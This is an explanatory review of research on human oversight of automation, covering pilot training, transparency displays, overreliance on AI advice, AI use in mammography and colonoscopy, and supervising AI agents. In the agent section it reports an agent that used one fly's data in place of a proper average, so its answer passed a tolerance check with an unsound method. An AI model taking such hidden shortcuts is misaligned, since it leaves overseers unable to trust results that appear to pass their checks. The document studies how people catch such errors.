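Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls, where earlier training usually stopped at the approach to a stall. They must also train pilots to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed, which Air France 447's copilots had not practiced at altitude. According to Flight Safety Foundation, simulators need special approval for full-stall training because their software must reproduce how an aircraft behaves at a high angle of attack, and manufacturers often lack the data. European regulators have also added surprise and startle to crew training.

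Rules on everyday hand flying are less strict. EASA (2025), the European Union's aviation regulator, refers airlines to an advisory FAA circular from November 2022 on flight path management. EASA's own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), says its recommendations are not mandatory. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that the FAA wants airlines to give pilots more opportunities and freedom to fly by hand, while EASA wants pilots to assess the risk adequately when they do.

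Pilots' practice at hand flying on ordinary flights remains uneven. In the survey that Halldale describes, 30 percent of 23 airlines admitted to knowing little about how well their pilots fly by hand. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand flying with passengers on board, and that pilots avoid it because the airline's flight-data monitoring might flag their deviations. Monitoring that would catch sloppy flying could therefore also discourage the practice needed to correct it. The survey is small, and the training managers and chief pilots who answered it were partly assessing their own departments.

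Accident rates are too low to show quickly whether any of these measures work. At 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one about every 14 years, so it could take decades to detect even a halving of the rate. Simulator tests can show an effect sooner, provided the pilots do not know what is coming. An airline could test its crews on an unannounced failure before changing its training and on a different one of similar difficulty a year later, with some crews keeping the old training for comparison.

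## Whether explanations help people catch a machine's errors, 2011 to now

Instead of changing the operator's training, designers can make the machine more transparent, so that it shows operators what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Boeing did the opposite with MCAS. According to *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), the company considered a light that would warn pilots of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure indicator for a larger system. In emails, Boeing staff also called for removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and training.

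Pilots fighting a hidden automated function would probably have done better if a display had shown what it was doing. There is less evidence that explanations help people catch a machine's errors in general. In experiments, explanations have mostly helped people follow good advice. They have helped people catch bad advice mainly when they made the answer easy to check.

### What, why and what next

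The most prominent model of transparency, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014 for military decision aids, has three levels. Suppose a coastguard's decision aid recommends sending a boat rather than a drone to look for a missing swimmer.

| Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| 1. What the system is doing | It recommends the boat. Arrival time counts for 80 percent of the choice and fuel for 20 percent |
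| 2. Why | The boat needs 12 minutes. The drone needs 15, including 5 for a headwind |
| 3. What it expects next | The boat will arrive at 2:12 p.m. with 60 percent of its fuel left. Confidence is 70 percent, because the sea may get rougher |

Suppose the aid has left out a current that will slow the boat by six minutes, so the drone would get there first. Nothing at the first level looks wrong. The second level lists a headwind for the drone and no current for the boat, so an operator could catch the error there, but only by already knowing about the current. The arrival time and confidence figure at the third level are both calculated without the current, so the arrival time is wrong. Once the boat has left, the operator can see it falling behind the predicted arrival time, but by then the search has lost several minutes.

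### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested three levels of transparency on people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reports a later experiment of the same kind, people given more transparency used the advice more accurately, without taking longer or finding the work harder. The 2024 paper also cites several reviews, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), as evidence that transparency can have this effect in other tasks.

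Showing uncertainty had less consistent effects. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that it did not further increase operators' trust. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), it seemed to make the display less usable, although operators performed better.

The 2024 experiment measured separately how often people accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two vehicles on each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. When the advice was wrong, the aid had left out an environmental factor, such as rain, or miscalculated its effect. Students with a detailed display could spot these mistakes by comparing its graphs with the map. With this display, they accepted more of the right advice and reached correct decisions faster,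 but they did not reject any more of the wrong advice.

An overall score can improve even when people catch no more of a machine's errors. Psychologists often measure how well people tell right advice from wrong with a statistic called d′. It equals z(H) + z(R), where H is the share of right advice a person accepts, R is the share of wrong advice they reject, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a person accepts 80 percent of right advice and rejects 60 percent of wrong advice, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or 1.09. If a better display raises acceptance of right advice to 90 percent and changes nothing else, d′ rises to 1.28 + 0.25, or 1.53. If the advice is right 75 percent of the time, the person's share of correct decisions also rises, from 75 to 82.5 percent, but they still reject only 60 percent of the wrong advice.

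Some students also saw whether the aid was "highly" (90 percent) or "somewhat" (60 percent) confident in its advice. When the aid was less confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, so the information gave them no overall advantage.

Other experiments of this kind suggest that the benefit of transparency depends on whether people expect errors. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the aid would be before each block of missions. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they expected lower reliability, but not when they expected higher reliability. In the second case, they may not have examined the details of a machine they expected to be right. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice.

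Professionals seem to benefit from some transparent displays. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews appeared to perform better when displays showed the activity of local devices, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation carried out whole operating procedures, and displaying its activity did not produce the same benefit. Perhaps this is because a crew can see what one controller is doing at a glance but has to follow a procedure through many steps.

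van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, also studied professionals, asking 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions. The 2024 paper counts their work among several studies of experts that generally support transparency.

Skraaning and colleagues are more skeptical of the three-level model. They found that its effects on workload and situation awareness were weak or inconsistent, and that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels. In Mercado's experiment, trust increased only in some blocks of the data. Skraaning and colleagues also warn that showing everything can overload operators, as it did in a 2009 simulator experiment. They see little reason to show drivers the workings of a car's electronic stability control, which corrects skids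 silently and saves thousands of lives a year.

### Advice from AI systems

Computer scientists studied the same problem by testing whether people make better decisions when they can see how an AI system reached its answer. Most of the systems they tested were much simpler than today's.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with a statistical model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in people's estimates came from the presentation.

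People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had learned something about how it worked, but they did not follow its predictions for ordinary apartments any more closely than people who couldn't see it. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so its price was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

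In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they gave some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

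Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting that explanations improve decisions had used AI systems much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation 75 percent. People given the advice would have done better still by accepting all of it, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to agree would have looked like a success.

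Bansal and colleagues tested people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. In their studies, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82 percent and the AI scored 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation scored about 88 percent.

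With explanations, people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly canceled out in the average. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves. When participants described how they had worked, 42 percent mentioned using the explanations, but only 5 percent described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

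At the time, no automated method could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, including an argument for each wrong option. Language models can now write such arguments in seconds, which makes it much easier to attach a persuasive case to a wrong answer.

Another remedy is to make people think before they accept the advice, such as by having them decide first or wait for the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on this by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). People accepted the advice less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would probably get one that worked less well.

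### When checking is cheaper than redoing

Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason for these disappointing results. In most of the experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the ingredients as its explanation, adding up the calories of each ingredient is about as hard as estimating the whole meal.

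Researchers had 731 people solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation. Explanations helped more when they were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

A simple calculation shows why effort and reward would have these effects. A person who receives advice can accept it, ignore it and solve the problem, or check it and solve the problem only if the check fails. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from a wrong answer, S the cost of solving the problem and V the cost of checking. If solving and checking never go wrong, the average costs are:

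- accepting: pL
- solving: S
- checking: V + pS

The table measures everything in seconds of effort. Solving a maze takes 60 seconds. Unless a row gives different values, the advice is wrong 20 percent of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer equals 200 seconds of work.

| Situation | Accept | Solve | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 10 seconds | 40 | 60 | 22 | Check |
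| Checking takes 50 seconds | 40 | 60 | 62 | Accept |
| Checking takes 50 seconds, and a wrong answer costs 400 | 80 | 60 | 62 | Solve |
| Checking takes 10 seconds, and the advice is wrong once in 10,000 times | 0.02 | 60 | 10 | Accept |

The last row shows the familiar problem of supervising a very reliable machine, where even an easy check is rarely worth the effort. The advice in the vehicle, review and logic experiments was wrong between about a sixth and a third of the time, so participants had a much better reason to check than most supervisors do. Gegoff's participants made better use of transparency when they expected a less reliable aid, which is roughly consistent with the calculation.

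Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached that answer. Their survey lists 29 results from published studies. The explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the AI also outperformed both when they had no explanations.

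The perfect split is impressive, but Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already published. Someone who knows that an explanation helped may be more inclined to decide that it allowed verification. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding a way out of a maze may mean trying many dead ends, but a person can confirm a highlighted route by following it with a finger. This works only for some answers. If the AI answers that the maze has no way out, it has no route to show. If it highlights a route that runs through a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

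When a program predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, an explanation might show that it gave most weight to the defendant's age and earlier arrests. A judge can consider whether those weights seem sensible, but cannot tell from them whether the prediction is correct. In Fok and Weld's survey, none of the studies of this task found that explanations produced better decisions than the person or the AI alone.

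An explanation can also be quick to read without being a good check. The beer reviews in Bansal's study had the most influential words highlighted, and reading those takes much less time than reading the whole review. But a reader who stops at a highlighted sentence of praise may miss a complaint at the end. In a pilot study, highlighting evidence for both possible answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice but did not improve their overall accuracy.

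The result of the vehicle experiment is harder to explain by the effort of checking. The detailed display exposed the aid's mistakes, but it did not lead the students to reject more of the aid's wrong advice. Comparing three graphs with the map may have taken almost as much effort as choosing a vehicle unaided, and the students had at most 25 seconds for each mission. The experiment also included missions on which the aid made a mistake but still recommended the right vehicle, so finding a mistake did not show that the recommendation was wrong.

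These explanations are plausible, but they rely on estimates of the effort of checking made after the result is known, which would let the theory fit almost any result. Researchers could measure that effort beforehand. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed one way to do this in their last maze study, which measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. People valued an explanation more when it was easier to understand and when the maze was harder.

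### Errors the explanation was not designed to reveal

The designers of the vehicle display knew which two mistakes the aid would make and built the display so that it could reveal both. Nobody can design a display this way for a failure they haven't anticipated. If the map had put the search area in the wrong place, the graphs would have matched the map and supported a bad recommendation. Similarly, a person can confirm that a route avoids every wall on a building plan, but not that the plan is up to date. Displays of physical constraints in power plants have the same weakness when a fault leaves the displayed relationship intact.

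The apartment with three bathrooms is the closest of these cases to an error that the explanation was not designed to reveal. Nothing in the formula marked the price as a mistake, so people had to realize that the formula did not suit such an apartment. Seeing the formula made them less likely to correct the price, unless they had made their own estimate first or received a warning. The researchers could give that warning because they already knew which apartments were odd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested training a second model to flag unusual cases, but it could miss a case that was unusual in a way it did not measure.

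The visible formula did help the researchers, though. They invented the odd apartments after noticing that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they wrote that a hidden model would have been harder to analyze this way. Fok and Weld limited their argument to decisions about individual cases and accepted that explanations may help people debug a system. Explanations may therefore be more useful to people who look for a system's weaknesses before it enters service than to the operator on duty. The researchers had time to study the formula and could invent any apartment they liked, while the participants had practiced on ten apartments at most and had to price whichever came next.

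## Doctors working with AI: missed errors and lost skill, 2004 to now

Hospitals use AI to mark suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) and to point out growths during bowel examinations, and some doctors ask chatbots for a diagnosis. In experiments, doctors using AI miss many of its errors, including some they would probably not have made on their own. The evidence on whether doctors lose skill by using AI is less clear. Experienced doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after it came into routine use, but a larger Norwegian trial found no significant change.

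### Cancers the computer did not mark

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues had one group read mammograms with a computer aid that marked suspicious areas, and a separate group read the same mammograms without it. They deliberately included many cancers that the aid had failed to mark. The group with the aid found fewer of these cancers.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a newer study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. The study is small, and its cases contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

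An aid with this effect can still be worth having. Suppose the AI misses 10 percent of cancers, and readers' detection of those falls from 71 to 39 percent. That lowers overall detection by 3.2 percentage points. Overall detection still rises if the aid raises detection of the other 90 percent of cancers by more than about 3.6 points.

Screening does seem to work better with AI overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). Readers may still have overlooked cancers that the AI missed, but the extra cancers found with AI support outnumbered any lost this way.

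### Wrong ratings and wrong diagnoses

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

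| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop overstates the harm from bad advice because it is measured against readings with good advice, not unaided ones. The problem may also have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

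Trials with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, suggest that doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians who could consult it mostly failed to benefit from answers better than their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a modest improvement in a later trial of GPT-4.

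*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

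NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult the chatbot. Because everyone had taken the course and was offered advice, the trial can't show how much the course helped, or whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

Warnings seem to help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians took a similar test with ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw how accurate the model generally was, plus a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors favor this method because the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. If all the models made the same error, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

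Doctors may be more independent in real clinics. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale. But the notes could also look alike because the chatbot usually wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, so the result doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

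### Four Polish clinics, before and after AI

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a machine takes over the work that kept it in practice. The best-known evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

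*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centers that installed a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 procedures with the AI available. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

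Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The published counts also give the rates for each center.

| Center | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
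| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Figures fell most at the centers where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggested this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why Center 3's figure fell more than Center 2's, but it does not easily explain why the figures fell at all four centers, unless all four happened to start unusually high.

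The larger problem is that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age group and sex left the result almost unchanged. But the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37 percent of cases, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

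The colonoscopies done with AI after installation add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI arrived. In randomized trials, such systems had raised the detection rate by an average of about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case at least some of the apparent deskilling is an illusion. Or the doctors may have become less watchful even when the AI was on.

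### The replies

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, published in the American College of Gastroenterology's research digest, considered differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. She also thought it unclear whether all the later unaided patients had been randomly assigned to that group. She doubted that the result would carry over to American endoscopists because the doctors' overall rate of 25.7 percent was well below the US target of 35 percent.

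van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, accepted the finding but disputed its meaning. They argued that doctors who can rely on AI cues may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. The study offers little support for a compensating gain, since the doctors found no more advanced adenomas than before. In a reply in the same issue, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as generating a hypothesis for proper trials to test.

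"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if the effect is real. Long-haul pilots lose precision because they make few landings, but these endoscopists were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. Three months also seems too short for them to have forgotten a skill they had practiced for 28 years. A change in attention is more plausible. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI's help, and suggested that the doctors were waiting for its markers instead of searching. Such a habit could form quickly and might also disappear quickly.

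### A Norwegian trial and three years in Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

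| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but some of those with low rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the researchers adjusted for differences among the doctors and among the patients, the gain disappeared. Neither group had significantly gained or lost skill.

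The trial found no significant change in the experienced group, but this does not rule out a real one. Its 95 percent interval is compatible with a final rate from roughly 23 to 31 percent. By a standard calculation that treats the colonoscopies as independent, the group was large enough to give the trial about a 90 percent chance of detecting a six-point fall like the Polish one, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall.

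According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed one center for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Unaided detection did not decline after the center began using AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, while those with low rates stayed about the same. The team included developers of the AI system, and doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons.

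A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), drew a less reassuring conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors working without AI had found significantly more large adenomas, and had found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are generally harder to overlook than small polyps, so it seems at least as likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching didn't account for.

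### Whether the studies conflict

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent. The headline results differ, but the studies did not measure the same thing.

The most important difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians' last colonoscopies came on average about four months after those with AI, which leaves time for old habits to return. The AI had also made no detectable difference to these doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

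The studies also counted different growths. The Polish measure included adenomas of any size, confirmed under a microscope. The Norwegian measure left out growths that doctors judged by eye to be under 5 millimeters. If doctors who are used to AI mainly stop noticing tiny adenomas, the loss would show up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian trial. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation.

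Chance could explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69 in Poland (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Among experienced Norwegian doctors, the equivalent figure for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). If the true effect were the same in both countries, two studies of this size would differ by at least this much about 7 percent of the time. The Norwegian trial has the stronger design, and it makes a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely. It provides much less evidence about doctors who rely on AI every day and lose it without warning, which is the situation of most operators when automation fails.

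None of these studies covers doctors who learn with AI from the start, so they don't test Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators. The Norwegian trial required its endoscopists to have already done at least 100 colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combined five randomized trials, names unaided performance after AI-assisted training as the priority for future research.

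### From a missed polyp to a faulty AI

None of these studies required doctors to discover that an AI had started to fail in a way its makers had not foreseen, or to work out why. The endoscopists were looking for adenomas, which were familiar to them, and researchers in the chatbot trials planted errors chosen because a competent physician could recognize them. The studies also did not compare doctors who understood how the AI worked with doctors who did not.

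Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its alerts with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. The model's inaccuracy was a silent defect, an error that sets off no alarm and passes the checks provided. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge a model's accuracy across a population. More skill at recognizing sepsis would have helped them with individual patients, but probably would not have revealed the failure rate.

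Doctors' unaided skill still helps reveal such a failure. Suppose a software update stops an AI from marking a flat type of polyp that one patient in 100 has. A doctor who examines 500 patients will see about five with this polyp. A doctor who finds 71 percent of unmarked growths, the unaided rate in the eye-tracking study, will notice three or four of the polyps, and one who finds 39 percent will notice about two. Either doctor might dismiss them as the AI's ordinary misses, but a hospital that pooled reports from 20 such doctors would have about 71 cases to examine at the higher rate and 39 at the lower.

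van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it off. The same records could expose a faulty AI, because detection would be lower on the days it was on. That works only if the doctors' unaided performance is a sound yardstick. In Poland, the AI appeared to add 2.9 points when compared with unaided colonoscopies from the same months, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors had managed before it arrived. If the doctors really had become less watchful, a hospital that checked only the later figures would have concluded that the AI was helping.

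## People overseeing AI agents, 2023 to now

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The user sets a goal, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out. A radiologist who doubts an AI's rating can look at the mammogram, but someone supervising an agent may have to judge a long piece of work that they neither did nor watched. In the most direct experiment so far, programmers missed most of the hidden errors in an agent's code and were usually confident that the code was right. Some evidence suggests that people learn less when AI does their work, but very little suggests that supervising agents damages skills they already have.

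### More to check than an answer

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh study how a computational biology laboratory tests agents. They point out that users delegate judgment as well as labor, because the agent chooses the procedure. A user can therefore check the result and still not know whether the procedure was sound.

In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly's data for the whole group instead of averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

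The lead researcher also described an error that could be hard to spot even in the details. The programming language Python numbers the frames of a video from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label ends up one frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs, and the graph looks plausible.

Reading everything an agent did may take longer than doing the task. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

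Many agents also ask permission before a consequential step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. If an agent asks 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

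In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent once produced correct code, once produced code with a silent defect that passed the tests supplied with the task, and once produced code that visibly failed those tests, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

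They fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 (79 percent) of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so their confidence would have been little help in choosing which code to review again.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' bills, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. For a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, it would give a total of $50 instead of zero. To find the defect by testing, a participant had to think of trying a refund. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

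Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Step | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. Of the 43 failures, 34 happened because the participant never produced evidence of the defect, 5 because they misread the evidence, and 4 because they recognized the defect but did not fix it. Participants therefore failed mostly at detection, whereas the airline crews who mishandled engine malfunctions mostly went wrong in diagnosis or recovery.

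Nearly all participants did some checking, but in 23 tasks it was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own code.

### Who found the defects

People who rated themselves better at Python fixed more silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent. This supports the view that knowledge of the work helps people catch errors nobody has warned them about, although even the advanced programmers left over 40 percent unfixed.

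Experience with AI agents did not predict success, but with 36 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to pass the usual statistical test. The correlation for Python skill only just passed, at 0.34.

Whether a defect was fixed depended at least as much on the defect as on the person. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 tasks. In another task, the code merged two classes in the same room if one began exactly when the other ended, and only 1 participant in 12 fixed it. The overall figure of 39 percent is an average for these six defects, so a different set could have produced a very different figure.

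Visible failures may have made people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50 percent). When one correct task came between them, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9 percent). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 tasks came from only six people. The paper also reports that participants fixed 40 percent of all silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, which would be 14 of 35, but the two counts above add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 percent.

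A larger improvement came between rounds. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice and suspicion could each explain some of this. One participant said the results had suggested that "there might be a trap". Real supervisors seldom get such prompt and complete feedback, because nobody knows which errors they have missed.

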